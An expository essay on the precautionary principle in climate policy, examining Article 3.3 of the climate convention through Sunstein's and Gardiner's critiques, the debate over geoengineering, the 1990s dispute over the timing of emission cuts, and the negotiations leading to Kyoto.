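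The World Charter requires the company to show that the benefits outweigh the potential damage. It can do this with the first laboratory's figures, because a 5% chance of losing $20 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion, and twenty years of savings come to $6 billion before any discounting. But the laboratories disagree about how the gas behaves in soil, so its effects are not fully understood, and under the Charter the gas should not go on sale even if the savings were ten times larger.

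During the five years of testing, customers save $1.5 billion under Rio Principle 15, while some gas leaks, possibly permanently, and nobody has to pay for the tests. Under the Charter, customers forgo those savings, and the company has a strong reason to pay for the tests because it cannot sell the gas without them. If the tests are inconclusive, the gas stays on the market under Principle 15 and off it under the Charter. A company could wait forever to sell a product under the Charter, because scientists fully understand the effects of very few products.

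If Article 3.3 covered farmland as well as the climate, it would produce nearly the same result as Rio Principle 15. The officials could still reject a ban as too expensive, but they should not use the laboratories' disagreement as a reason to postpone it.

If the new gas would replace an older one that poisons 50 repair workers a year, the Charter's rule would keep the new gas off the market and the poisonings would continue.

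### Sunstein's objection

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong precaution, applied consistently, forbids every course of action, including inaction, because there are risks on all sides. An agency that withholds a new medicine until it is sure the drug is safe protects some patients from side effects but leaves others to die of the disease. A country that gives up nuclear power avoids meltdowns but may burn more coal. If every option creates a threat of serious harm, a rule against creating such threats forbids them all and gives no guidance.

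Sunstein also explained why people still believe the principle guides them. They notice some risks and overlook others. A recent accident is easy to recall, a loss feels worse than missing out on an equal gain, and many people assume that nature is benign and new technology is not. The principle then seems clearly to require avoiding whichever risk they have noticed.

Applegate, who is sympathetic to precaution, concedes that people sometimes use it with little regard for the consequences. His example is Zambia, which refused genetically modified crops as food aid during a famine in 2002, although it was uncertain whether the crops would cause harm.

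The objection is weaker when applied to the actual texts. The World Charter restricts "activities", and keeping a new gas off the market is not normally an activity, so the Charter does give an answer. But the rule then counts the harms of the new gas and ignores those of the old one. A defender would have to explain why a poisoned repair worker matters less than a damaged field. The Wingspread group partly addressed this problem by asking for a comparison of all the alternatives, including no action. But the philosophers Turner and Hartzell (2004) complain that the version of the principle they examine does not indicate what to do when concern for the environment and concern for human health conflict, or how much precaution is too much.

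There may also be a third option. Chlorine in drinking water creates by-products that may cause cancer, but without treatment the water can carry cholera. Applegate points out that a city can treat its water with ozone and avoid both dangers. He thinks one purpose of precaution is to make people look for such alternatives. This helps only where a safe enough alternative exists, which has to be checked in each case.

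Weak clauses largely avoid the contradiction because they do not forbid anything. Under Article 3.3, a government can compare the risks of acting and not acting, as long as it does not use a lack of certainty as a reason to postpone protection. The contradiction returns when the proposed protection is itself dangerous.

### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight away from the Earth to cool it. The most discussed method would use aircraft to spray sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, where it forms tiny reflective droplets. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines is evidence that this can work. It put millions of tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about half a degree Celsius the following year.

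The method would be cheap compared with replacing the world's power stations, but it could shift rainfall and damage the ozone layer. It would do nothing about the carbon dioxide that makes the oceans more acidic. If people masked a large amount of warming for decades and then suddenly stopped, temperatures would rise very quickly.

Strong precaution forbids spraying aerosols to cool the planet, since nobody fully understands the effects. It also forbids the emissions that would make anyone consider spraying. The world can follow both bans if it stops emitting in time. But if emissions have already caused dangerous warming, following both bans leaves people with that warming, and Sunstein's objection that strong precaution forbids every option applies in full.

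Article 3.3 can support research into the technique. The lawyers Jesse Reynolds and Floor Fleurke argued in 2013 that research on climate engineering could be a precautionary response to climate change. The article recommends measures to mitigate the adverse effects of climate change. Cooling might do this, so doubts about whether it would work should not be a reason to postpone studying it. A supporter can also cite the article's preference for the lowest possible cost.

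Article 3.3 can also support the opposite case. It first calls for measures against the causes of climate change, and reflecting sunlight leaves the greenhouse gases in place. Spraying also poses a threat of serious damage, so a government that starts it as a precaution may create the kind of danger that precaution is meant to prevent. Many opponents also fear that research would give governments an excuse to cut emissions more slowly. If they are right, research would undermine the measures that Article 3.3 recommends most directly.

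The wording of Article 3.3 fits the case for geoengineering research somewhat better than the case against it. Its rule about uncertainty protects measures against climate change, and a ban on geoengineering is not obviously such a measure. Opponents have firmer support in a 2010 decision under the UN biodiversity convention. The convention's members cited the precautionary approach and invited governments to ensure that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place without an adequate scientific basis, except for small-scale studies in a controlled setting.

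In 2021 researchers at Harvard University planned to fly a balloon over northern Sweden to test equipment for a later experiment. The flight would not have released any particles. The Saami Council, which represents an indigenous people of the region, objected along with Swedish environmental groups, and the organisers called it off. Harvard ended the project in 2024. The balloon posed almost no physical danger, so the dispute was about where the research might lead, and none of the six clauses in the table has a rule for that.

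### Preparing for the worst case

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied to critics of precaution by limiting when it applies. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he started from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied to every decision, the rule would absurdly forbid crossing a road to meet a friend, because the worst outcome of crossing is death.

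Gardiner therefore used maximin only under certain conditions, most of which he took from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, or good reason to distrust the ones they have.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
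- The outcomes they are considering are realistic, which excludes far-fetched stories.

Crossing the road fails the first condition, since people know roughly how dangerous it is. The refrigerator gas comes closer to meeting the conditions, because the laboratories disagree about the probability of harm and customers could probably do without slightly cheaper refrigerators. Whether the damage to farmland would be unacceptable depends on how much food the country would lose and whether it could buy more. If the gas were instead the only cure for a common cancer, it would clearly fail the second condition, and the rule would no longer recommend keeping it off the market.

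Gardiner thought climate change plausibly meets the conditions because the probabilities of the worst outcomes are unreliable, those outcomes could be catastrophic, and the world could bear the cost of cutting emissions. The last claim is the easiest to dispute. A slightly slower rise in income may matter little to a rich country, but a poor country that gives up cheap coal could lose hospitals and schools.

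In many cases this answers Sunstein's objection about paralysis, because the rule applies only where one option has a worst outcome that people can accept. The same limit excludes some of the hardest decisions, which might include large-scale solar geoengineering. The worst outcome of spraying could be a failed monsoon or a sudden jump in temperature, and the worst outcome of not spraying could be uncontrolled warming. If people cannot accept either, Gardiner's conditions do not identify a safe choice.

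In *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), Sunstein also proposed his own precautionary principle for catastrophic harm, under which regulators should take special measures against a potential catastrophe even when they cannot reliably estimate its likelihood. He compared such measures to insurance. A family insures its house without expecting a fire, but it checks the premium first and would not pay half its income. Likewise, regulators should consider what the protection costs, what new risks it creates and whether a cheaper method would work.

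Sunstein's rule has a higher threshold than Article 3.3, since a harm can be serious without being catastrophic. The gas might not meet it, because a rich country could survive a loss of $20 billion over a century. Once the threshold is met, though, his rule gives more guidance about how much to do, which Article 3.3 leaves almost entirely to the Parties. It also requires regulators to count the dangers of the protective measure itself, which makes it better suited to geoengineering. But it would not settle the dispute over geoengineering, because regulators would still have to compare two possible catastrophes without knowing the probability of either.

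With these limits, Sunstein and Gardiner are closer than their reputations suggest. Both would act to prevent some very bad outcomes even without reliable probabilities, and would consider what people have to give up. They still disagree, mostly about how far to depart from ordinary cost-benefit analysis when the estimates are poor.

### Is weak precaution too weak?

The opposite criticism is that weak precaution is trivial. In *Precautions & nature*, an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Sunstein describes the weak versions as ones "to which no reasonable person could object", and quotes Rio Principle 15 as an example. People buy smoke alarms and wear seat belts without proof that they will ever need them, so a clause that merely allows governments to take precautions without proof seems to add nothing.

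The position of the United States supports this criticism. Applegate recounts that in January 2002 John Graham, a senior official in the administration of George W. Bush, compared a universal precautionary principle to a unicorn. Yet in the same speech Graham said that his government supported precautionary approaches to managing risk. The OECD study also lists the United States among those holding that a lack of full certainty should not prevent action on a risk that warrants it. Since the United States was the principle's leading opponent, accepting this much probably committed it to little.

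Weak versions of the precautionary principle can still be useful, because governments and companies have often used scientific uncertainty as a reason for delay, whatever they accepted in principle. Sunstein himself thought the weak versions useful against private groups that demand unambiguous evidence of harm. Governments made the same demand over acid rain. In 1985 several European countries and Canada agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by at least 30%. Britain and the United States stayed out, and both gave the unsettled science as one of their reasons. Britain did not begin fitting its power stations with equipment to remove sulphur until later, and the US Congress did not pass a large national cut until 1990.

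A weak clause would have removed one of their arguments, but it would not have forced either government to sign, because both also objected to the cost and to how the agreement measured the cuts. They would have had to defend those objections openly, which might have been harder than asking for more research. The benefit is modest, and its size depends on whether anyone holds the government to the reasons it gives.

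A US Supreme Court decision shows how little the weak rule can achieve alone. In 1978 the federal workplace safety agency lowered the limit for benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. Most of the evidence of cancer came from workers exposed to levels far above 10 parts per million. The oil industry sued, and in 1980 the court struck down the new limit because the agency had not shown that the old one posed a significant risk. Under the leading opinion, the agency did not need "anything approaching scientific certainty", but it did bear the burden of proof. It did not restore the limit of 1 part per million until 1987.

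## The dispute over when to cut emissions, 1992–1997

Article 3.3 says that governments should not use uncertainty as a reason to delay climate measures, and that they should keep the cost of those measures as low as possible. In 1996 three researchers in the United States argued that the cheapest way to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations was to postpone most emission cuts. If they were right, the provision on low costs gave governments a reason to delay, even though the article was also meant to discourage delay.

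The argument came at an awkward time, after the Parties had agreed at their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, that the developed countries' commitments were inadequate and had opened the talks that led to the Kyoto Protocol.

### The case for cutting later

The IPCC had drawn up illustrative paths on which the concentration of carbon dioxide levels off at 350, 450, 550, 650 or 750 parts per million (ppm). The concentration was about 280 ppm before industrialisation and 354 ppm in 1990. In *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations* (1996), the climate scientist Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds pointed out that nobody had tried to determine whether these paths were a realistic way to give up fossil fuels. They drew new paths to the same concentrations, with smaller cuts at first and faster ones later.

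Michael Grubb, a British energy researcher who became their main critic, described their path for 550 ppm as one in which annual emissions rise for forty years, from just under 7 billion tonnes of carbon to about 11 billion. Emissions then fall by about 2 billion tonnes over the next forty years, and faster after that. Grubb's paper and another by the three researchers and Howard Gruenspecht appear in Nakićenović, Nordhaus and colleagues' *Climate Change* (1996), the proceedings of a workshop held in Austria that year.

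Wigley and his co-authors argued for cutting emissions later, partly because power stations, houses and vehicles last for decades and scrapping them early wastes money. A utility that replaces a coal plant when it wears out pays only the extra cost of a cleaner one, while a utility that closes the plant halfway through its life also loses the remaining years of service. Low-carbon technology was also getting cheaper, so the same cut would probably cost less in 2020 than in 1996.

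The third reason was discounting, which means giving less weight to later costs. Suppose removing a tonne of carbon costs $100 in any year and investments return 5% a year. Then $31 invested in 1996 would grow to the $100 needed to remove a tonne in 2020. The fourth reason was that oceans and plants absorb carbon dioxide gradually, so they have more time to take up a tonne emitted early. Emitting earlier therefore lets people emit more in total and still end at the same concentration.

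For the workshop, the researchers compared four economic models in which rich countries had to cut their emissions by 20% by 2010. With fixed yearly limits and no trade in emission rights with poorer countries, the average loss grew to 2.4% of the rich countries' income within about 25 years. When the rich countries could buy cuts abroad and choose when to make them, the global cost fell by more than 80%. Buying cuts abroad alone saved well over half, so flexible timing accounted for the smaller part of the gain.

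Near its end, the paper reminded negotiators of "the injunction of Article 3" and quoted the words on cost-effectiveness, but it left out the first half of the same sentence, on scientific certainty.

The 1996 paper did not recommend doing nothing. It warned that people could emit only a finite amount of carbon in total, so cuts could not be postponed indefinitely, and in its example some had to begin early. Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha Duong (1998) wrote that readers often took the paper as a "no action" message anyway. They thought those readers had confused action with abatement, the emission cuts themselves. A government that plans cities around railways may cut few emissions for ten years, but it has to start planning now if it wants large cuts later.

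### Grubb's reply

Grubb had a counter-argument for each of the four reasons. He agreed that closing good plants early was wasteful, but argued that companies build new ones every year, and a country can make those cleaner without scrapping anything. On the delayed path to 550 ppm, the world would add carbon-burning equipment that emits 4 billion tonnes a year, besides replacing much of what it already had. He estimated that this would mean investing in at least as much new carbon-based equipment over the next few decades as all the world's energy systems then contained. The world would have to retire much of it a few decades later.

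On technology, he replied that most progress comes from companies trying to sell something. The cost of wind energy fell threefold in the 1980s, when California created an artificial market for it. If governments postpone the cuts, companies have less reason to develop the technology that is supposed to make them cheap. The argument is plausible but hard to quantify. Schwoon and Tol later included this kind of technological learning in a model with slow-changing energy systems and found that it had only a small effect on the best size of early cuts, and might even reduce it.

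Discounting applies to climate damage as well as to the cost of cuts, and delaying cuts makes some of the damage happen sooner. Emitting early also warms the planet faster. On the delayed path to 550 ppm, average temperature would rise over 20% faster during the first fifty years than on the IPCC's path. Grubb thought that people and ecosystems might cope less well with fast change than with slow change, although he conceded that nobody knew how much the speed mattered.

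Grubb's most important objection was that the comparison assumed a known target. If the world followed the delayed path until 2020 and then learned that it had to stay below 450 ppm, it would have to dismantle or convert more than two-thirds of its carbon-based infrastructure within about thirty years. Wigley objected to being criticised for this, since the 1996 paper was mainly scientific and contained no economic modelling. Grubb answered that its economic statements had received much political attention.

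Grubb did not want drastic cuts either. He favoured cheap measures and cleaner new investment, and advised against spending heavily on immature technology.

### An uncertain ceiling

In November 1997, shortly before governments met in Kyoto, *Nature* published an attempt to put numbers on this objection. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, used a model that finds the cheapest emission path under a ceiling on carbon dioxide. The cost of cutting in any year is proportional to

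x² + D²A²

where x is the fraction by which people have cut emissions below the projected level, A is the change in that fraction since the year before, and D is the number of years the energy system typically needs to change. The first term is the lasting cost of running a cleaner economy. The second is the cost of getting there, which rises with the square of the speed. A country that makes the same cut in five years instead of twenty pays sixteen times as much a year in adjustment costs, for a quarter as many years, so it pays four times as much in all.

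Existing models behaved roughly as if D were 20 years, a reasonable average for cars, appliances and power stations. The researchers also tried 50 years, because roads and buildings last longer and new energy sources had taken about half a century to grow from 1% to 50% of their potential. They used discount rates of 3% and 5%. They then asked what to do if the right ceiling was equally likely to be 450, 550 or 650 ppm and nobody would know which until 2020.

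| Ceiling | Cheapest cut by 2020, below projected emissions | Extra cost of starting in 2020 instead of 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm, known from the start | 19–24% | 25–72% |
| 550 ppm, known from the start | 3–7% | 2–10% |
| 650 ppm, known from the start (one case only) | 3% | 4% |
| 450, 550 or 650 ppm, known in 2020 | 9–14% | Not reported |
| 450, 550 or 650 ppm, known in 2035 (one case only) | 21% | Not reported |

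If the ceiling is known to be 550 ppm, these results support Wigley and his co-authors, since waiting more than twenty years adds little to the cost. The best cut is larger when the ceiling could be 450, 550 or 650 ppm, even though the average is still 550 ppm. With D at 50 years and a 5% discount rate, the best cuts for the three ceilings, if known, are 20%, 4% and 3%, which average 9%, but the best cut under uncertainty is 11%. This is because having to rush to 450 ppm costs much more than having been too careful for 650 ppm. Early cuts are more valuable the later the ceiling becomes known, because more carbon-burning equipment is in place by then.

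The practical disagreement was smaller than the rhetoric on either side suggested. These cuts were all measured against a projection in which emissions rose to about 11 billion tonnes of carbon in 2020. Even under uncertainty, the cheapest path allowed emissions of around 10 billion tonnes that year, well above the 1997 level. The cuts were, however, in addition to any no-regrets measures.

The calculation is weak mainly because the researchers chose the probabilities themselves and treated each ceiling as absolute. A government that could exceed 450 ppm slightly, accepting some damage, would have less reason to hurry. The researchers also tested a different cost formula, which gave cuts of 6–15% under uncertainty, so the result does not depend entirely on the squared terms.

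The model finds the cheapest way to stay under a ceiling, without estimating climate damage. This is cost-effectiveness in the literal sense of Article 3.3. The cost clause can therefore support early cuts as well as late ones, depending on whether the analyst takes into account that the ceiling is unknown.

### The IPCC on precaution and cost

The IPCC had reviewed much of this work in its 1995 report on the economics of climate change, and described the choice as a balance between two risks. Governments that cut emissions quickly might scrap equipment unnecessarily, but if they delayed, they might have to cut even faster later and scrap more. Some studies estimated that delay would cost little, while others stressed its extra risks. According to the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, there was no consensus.

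No-regrets measures could improve efficiency by perhaps 10–30% over two to three decades at no net cost. The IPCC concluded that governments had reasons to go further, namely the risk of net damage, aversion to risk, and the precautionary principle. This was its clearest statement that precaution justified measures with a net cost, but it did not say how much cost was justified.

The answer to that question depended heavily on the discount rate. In the report's example, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $370 today at a rate of 1% and $7.60 at 5%. According to the report, economists were likely to go on disagreeing about the right rate.

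### A two-period example

A simple example shows what a government needs to know to choose between acting now and waiting. Suppose a threat could be mild or severe. Acting now costs 10 and averts all the harm. Waiting costs nothing if the threat is mild. If the threat is severe, a government that waited pays 30 for hurried cuts and still suffers irreversible damage worth 40.

Let p be the probability that the threat is severe. Waiting then costs 70p on average, and acting is cheaper when

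10 < 70p, or p > 10/70, which is about 14%.

More generally, if acting now costs c, hurried cuts cost k and the irreversible damage is H, the government should act now when p > c/(k + H).

A government that demands certainty before it acts would still wait at a probability of 90%, when waiting costs 63 on average and acting costs 10. Article 3.3 rules out that demand, but it does not set the 14% threshold, which comes entirely from the three cost figures. At a probability of 5%, waiting costs 3.5 on average. A government could then argue for waiting because it costs less than acting, and the article does not address that argument.

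The 14% also comes from a cost-benefit test, which requires valuing the irreversible damage at 40. Read literally, "cost-effective" does not require that valuation. If the government counts only its spending on cuts, it compares 10 now with 30p later and acts when the probability p exceeds 33%. Between 14% and 33%, it acts only if it also counts the damage. Article 3.3 mentions irreversible damage as a reason for concern but does not require governments to value it.

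Discounting can matter even more. If the 70 falls due in 25 years, it is worth about 21 today at a discount rate of 5%, and the threshold rises to 48%. At a rate of 1%, the threshold is only 18%. Two governments that accept the same science and Article 3.3 could therefore reach opposite decisions because they use different discount rates.

Governments can also take a partial step. Suppose spending 4 now on better building standards and research would let a government deal with a severe threat later for 15, with no lasting damage. If the probability of a severe threat is p, this costs 4 + 15p on average, which is less than either full action or waiting when p is between about 7% and 40%. That range is wide enough for a government to choose sensibly with only a rough idea of the odds.

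Bodansky recommended something similar at a law conference in January 2002, after serving as the US State Department's climate coordinator. As Mintz (2002) recounts in *Seeking Prudent Policy in the Face of Uncertainty*, he thought governments knew which direction policy should take but not where it should end up. He wanted them to start with modest measures and tighten them later, so that equipment could be retired on its usual schedule. He also suggested a safety valve that would relax a target if meeting it cost more than an agreed price.

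### When the prospect of learning favours waiting

In the example, waiting is attractive because the government learns whether the threat is severe before it spends anything. If the threat is mild, it has saved the 10. If the threat is severe, it pays 70 instead of 10 and is worse off by 60. Waiting is therefore better when

(1 − p)c > p(k + H − c).

The left side is the money a government saves by not taking a precaution it turns out not to need. The right side is the extra loss from waiting when the threat is real. The prospect of learning more is a reason to wait when the main thing people cannot undo is the spending, and a reason to act when it is the harm.

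The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out one side of this in 1974. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model with a tract of land that someone may develop now, later or never. Development is permanent. If the owner leaves the land alone in the first period and then learns its value, the expected benefit in the second period is

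E[max(B₀, B₁)]

where B₀ is the benefit of land still preserved and B₁ the benefit of developed land. An owner who must decide in advance gets only max(E[B₀], E[B₁]), the better of the two averages. The difference between the two expressions is the option value, and it is never negative.

Suppose a dam would be worth 50 in the second period, and the valley it floods would be worth either 20 or 100, with equal chances. An owner who must choose in advance keeps the valley, which is worth 60 on average. An owner who can learn the valley's value first builds the dam if the value is 20 and keeps the valley if it is 100, for an average of 75. The option to learn before choosing is therefore worth 15. Building the dam immediately gives up that option and yields 50 in the second period instead of an average of 75, so it makes sense only if the dam earns more than 25 extra in the first period.

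Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so emitting it, like flooding the valley, is hard to reverse. But a company's investment in a wind farm is also hard to reverse. An OECD guide to cost-benefit analysis explains that policy costs, like damage, can be irreversible, and that delay has an option value only if there is something to learn in the meantime. Arrow and Fisher's result therefore supports keeping options open, but in climate policy both acting and waiting close some options.

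Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked more generally whether the prospect of better scientific knowledge should lead a society to initially consume less of something that may prove harmful as it accumulates. They compared two societies that face the same risk, only one of which expects scientists to learn more about it.

Two effects pull in opposite directions. Better information will let people adjust, so they can expect to be richer and have less reason to worry today. But their future consumption will also depend on the news they get, which makes it more variable and gives them a reason to hold back. The second effect wins only if

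P ≥ 2A

where A measures how much people dislike risk (A = −v″/v′, for a utility function v) and P measures how strongly risk makes them save (P = −v‴/v″, which economists call prudence). This rule holds for small risks, for risks with two possible outcomes and for one common family of utility functions. Outside these cases, the answer can go either way.

In the version economists use most, a single number, γ, measures risk aversion, and the condition becomes γ ≤ 1. Published estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100. In one of the economists' simulations, with γ at 0.5, better information cut early consumption from 10 to 4, and to less than 2 when people could not remove the pollutant. With γ at 2 and removal possible, better information raised early consumption. Climate economists often choose values between 1 and 2, so, leaving irreversibility aside, the prospect of learning gives at best weak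 support for early cuts. When γ is 1, the two effects cancel, which may be why learning made little difference in several climate models that used this value.

These results create a difficulty for Article 3.3. A government that postpones a measure because it expects to know more in ten years, and because the money would be hard to recover, is using a lack of certainty as a reason for delay. The article says it should not, but the argument is sometimes economically sound. The best way to reconcile the article with the economics is probably to read it as saying that uncertainty alone does not justify delay. A government could then wait if it had compared the costs of waiting and acting, but it would have to show the comparison.

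### Weitzman and Nordhaus on extreme outcomes

Everything so far assumes that H, the irreversible damage, is moderate. If H is 40,000 instead of 40, the threshold in the example falls from 14% to about 0.025%, and the decision depends on a probability nobody can measure.

The American economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that climate policy may be like this. Scientists have little experience of extreme warming, so they are unsure even how wide the range of outcomes is. The probabilities of very bad outcomes then shrink slowly as the outcomes get worse, a pattern known as a fat tail. From 22 studies of how much a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet, he estimated roughly a 5% chance of more than 7°C and a 1% chance of more than 10°C.

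The effect on a cost-benefit analysis can be large. With γ at 2, an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people whose income has fallen to a tenth, and 10,000 times as much if it has fallen to a hundredth. If the chances of these outcomes are 1% and 0.1%, the first adds 1 to the expected value of a dollar saved for the future and the second adds 10. If each further tenfold fall in income is a tenth as likely as the last, the next adds 100, and the total has no limit. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. If the chances instead fell a thousandfold at each step, the contributions would shrink and the total would stay small. An analyst can also make the total finite by assuming that income cannot fall below some floor, but the answer then depends on the floor, for which there is almost no evidence.

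William Nordhaus, the economist whose models Weitzman was criticising, replied the same year in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*. He agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but thought the theorem held only under narrow conditions. It required people to be willing to pay almost anything to reduce a minute chance of extinction, and they do not behave like that. Governments, for example, spend only modest sums watching for asteroids. He also tested cases in his model where the climate was very sensitive to carbon dioxide. Catastrophe occurred only when high sensitivity was combined with steeply rising damage and a failure of policy, because governments that saw the danger coming could otherwise cut emissions in time.

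Nordhaus's first point is a convincing argument against an unlimited willingness to pay. His second is weaker because it depends on how early people recognise the danger and how quickly they can respond, which Wigley and Grubb disputed. Weitzman doubted that anyone could correct course in time, given how long carbon dioxide stays in the air. Neither economist relied on Article 3.3, but Weitzman's argument is close to the article's condition for precaution, since he treated severe and irreversible harm as a reason to act on weak evidence. The IPCC (2007) took a middle position, advising governments to use cost-benefit analysis as one input among others where they could not measure the consequences precisely.

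### How the dispute looks now

In 2021 the IPCC judged that a doubling of carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2 and 5°C of warming, a narrower range than before, so extreme outcomes now look less likely than Weitzman assumed. They are still possible, and the damage from a given amount of warming is still very uncertain.

The carbon-uptake argument is now much weaker. In 2009 several research groups showed that peak warming depends mainly on the total carbon dioxide people emit, almost regardless of when they emit it. Emitting earlier therefore does not let people emit more in total under a temperature limit.

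Wigley and his co-authors were right that technology would get much cheaper. The International Renewable Energy Agency estimates that the cost of electricity from large solar plants fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023. But this fall also supports Grubb's argument, because companies learned to make cheap panels partly by filling orders that German, Chinese and other subsidies had created. Cheap solar power would probably have come later if every government had waited for it.

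Dumas (2004) summarises the early studies as showing that a limit of 450 ppm or less requires significant early cuts, while above 550 ppm a delay of ten or twenty years costs little. The temperature limits that governments adopted in 2015 correspond roughly to the stricter case, 450 ppm or less. Ha-Duong and colleagues calculated that emissions on the cheapest path to 450 ppm would peak in 2015 at about 9 billion tonnes of carbon. Fossil fuel emissions were about 10 billion tonnes in 2019 and slightly more in 2025.

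Those 10 billion tonnes are close to what the three researchers recommended for 2020 under an uncertain ceiling. This was probably due more to luck than to precaution, since the collapse of Soviet industry held emissions down in the 1990s. By the researchers' reasoning, the world should have begun cutting sharply once it knew the ceiling was low. Inertia has made this difficult. Dan Tong and colleagues estimated in *Nature* in 2019 that existing power stations, factories, vehicles and buildings would emit about 660 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over their normal lives, more than the 580 billion tonnes then thought to leave an even chance of keeping warming within 1.5°C.

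The argument over timing now concerns overshoot, exceeding a limit for some decades before coming back below it. Wigley argued in 2003 that overshoot might save a lot of money, and Brian O'Neill and Michael Oppenheimer replied that a large overshoot could cause significant extra warming. The IPCC (2007) cites work by Malte Meinshausen, who found that overshoot was already inevitable for low targets because people could not cut emissions fast enough.

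To reverse the build-up of carbon dioxide in the air, people would have to remove it on a vast scale. In 2000, Gollier and colleagues thought it "rather unlikely" that this would be needed. Cheap removal would make emissions easier to undo and strengthen the case for waiting. So far, people have stored almost all the carbon they deliberately remove in forests and soils, where a fire can release it again.

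## The clause in the parties' own decisions: Kyoto and the 1.5°C limit

Article 3.3 was clearly relevant to two major decisions by the Parties. In Kyoto in 1997, they agreed on binding emission targets for developed countries, and in Paris in 2015, they added a warming limit of 1.5°C to their goals. Both times, some governments argued that the science was not good enough to justify the step.

Three questions help to judge whether the article influenced a decision. Did anyone cite it? Did the side that cited it get its way? Would the governments have decided the same thing without it? The article could have had no effect even where the side that cited it got its way, because that side might have prevailed anyway.

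The evidence on the third question is indirect, because the negotiations can't be repeated without Article 3.3. The article addresses only one objection, that the science is uncertain. It is most likely to have mattered if opponents relied on that objection and then dropped it. It explains less if they objected to the cost, or agreed because they got something in return. The article could also have had an unseen effect, by making governments too embarrassed to cite scientific uncertainty in public.

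### The Berlin Mandate

The first conference of the Parties had to review whether the developed countries' commitments were adequate, and negotiators discussed this at a preparatory session that opened in August 1994. According to *A Brief History of the Framework Convention on Climate Change*, some countries wanted a cautious approach because the scientific assessments were "essentially unchanged". The island states then submitted a draft protocol calling for a 20% cut in emissions by 2005.

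The conference met in Berlin in the spring of 1995 and adopted the Berlin Mandate, which opened the talks that led to Kyoto. Morrissey (1996) reprints the text in *Global Climate Change*, a report for the US Congress. The talks were to be guided by the convention, "including Article 3, in particular the principles in Article 3.1". The Parties quoted Article 3.1 in full, which concerns equity and the duty of rich countries to take the lead, but did not mention precaution separately.

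The Parties acted before the evidence was complete, since the IPCC had not yet reported that it could detect a human effect on the climate. But the convention required them to hold the review, and the existing aim for developed countries ran only to 2000, so they had to decide what to do after that. They also agreed only to negotiate. Developing countries accepted the mandate with a promise that it would bring them no new commitments, which helps to explain why the Parties singled out Article 3.1.

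### A discernible influence

Late in 1995 the IPCC concluded that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate". Five years earlier its scientists had thought unequivocal detection unlikely for a decade or more. The new conclusion was still cautious and did not settle how large the influence was, but it weakened the argument that the warming might be entirely natural.

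Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine diplomat who chaired the Kyoto negotiations, opened a session in March 1996 by recalling this finding and calling for progress on "precautionary measures", according to the *Report of the Third Session of the Ad Hoc Group* (1996). In practice the two arguments supported each other, though the combination is slightly odd, because a government with better evidence of harm has less need of a principle for acting without it. The IPCC's finding made the threat hard to deny, and precaution was a reason to act despite the remaining doubts.

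The main confrontation came at the second conference of the Parties, in Geneva in July 1996. *Summary report, 8–19 July 1996* (1996), by the reporting service Earth Negotiations Bulletin, lists Saudi Arabia, Oman, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Venezuela, Iran, Nigeria and Australia as saying that it was too early to make recommendations from the IPCC's report because its data were uncertain. Russia complained that the report did not identify how much human impact the climate could bear. OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, accused the IPCC of breaking the rules by implying that scientists agreed.

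*Highlights of UNFCCC COP-2* (1996) reports that Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who chaired the IPCC, told delegates that recommendations were "ultimately political judgements" and suggested they set tentative targets. Switzerland wanted governments to take low-cost measures immediately, including some beyond no-regrets measures.

The delegates could not agree and sent the final session two rival paragraphs. One treated the IPCC's report as a basis for urgent action, and the other stressed the lack of certainty in some of its findings. The session deleted both. Meanwhile, the ministers had written their own declaration, in which they recalled "the provisions of Article 3.3 concerning precautionary measures", endorsed the report and called for legally binding targets. This is the clearest use of the article in the negotiations before Kyoto. The conference only "took note" of the declaration,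 because Russia and the OPEC countries objected and Australia refused to accept the part about binding targets.

The ministers who cited Article 3.3 therefore largely got their way, though the article is less likely to be the reason. The biggest change in Geneva was that the United States accepted binding targets for the first time. Morrissey traces most of the declaration to a statement the American delegation had made the day before. The Americans wanted flexibility in return. They rejected common policies such as energy taxes, favoured trade in emission rights, and asked for targets between 2010 and 2020, which would suit the normal replacement of equipment.

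The opponents also kept making their objection. Four years after the INC adopted Article 3.3, eight governments cited a lack of certainty in open session. If the article had made that argument embarrassing, at least some of them would probably have used a different one.

### How Article 3 got into the Kyoto Protocol

The preamble of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol includes the line "Being guided by Article 3 of the Convention". *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge, 2000), an eyewitness history written for the UN, follows each sentence of the protocol through its drafts. No Party had proposed this line for the preamble. The European Union, Russia and the developing countries had asked for a separate article applying the convention's principles to the protocol, while the island states, Norway and a group of oil exporters wanted to repeat the principles they each preferred.

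Estrada wanted neither, because he feared that a debate on principles would use up negotiating time and stall the talks. Takao Shibata of Japan, who chaired the group on institutional matters, drafted a reference to "the principles contained in" Article 3 as part of the preamble. In October 1997 some participants objected to the word "principles", as the United States had done in 1992, and the drafters removed it. The final line, which was mainly a way to avoid discussing the principles, does not specify which paragraph of Article 3 is supposed to guide the Parties, or towards what.

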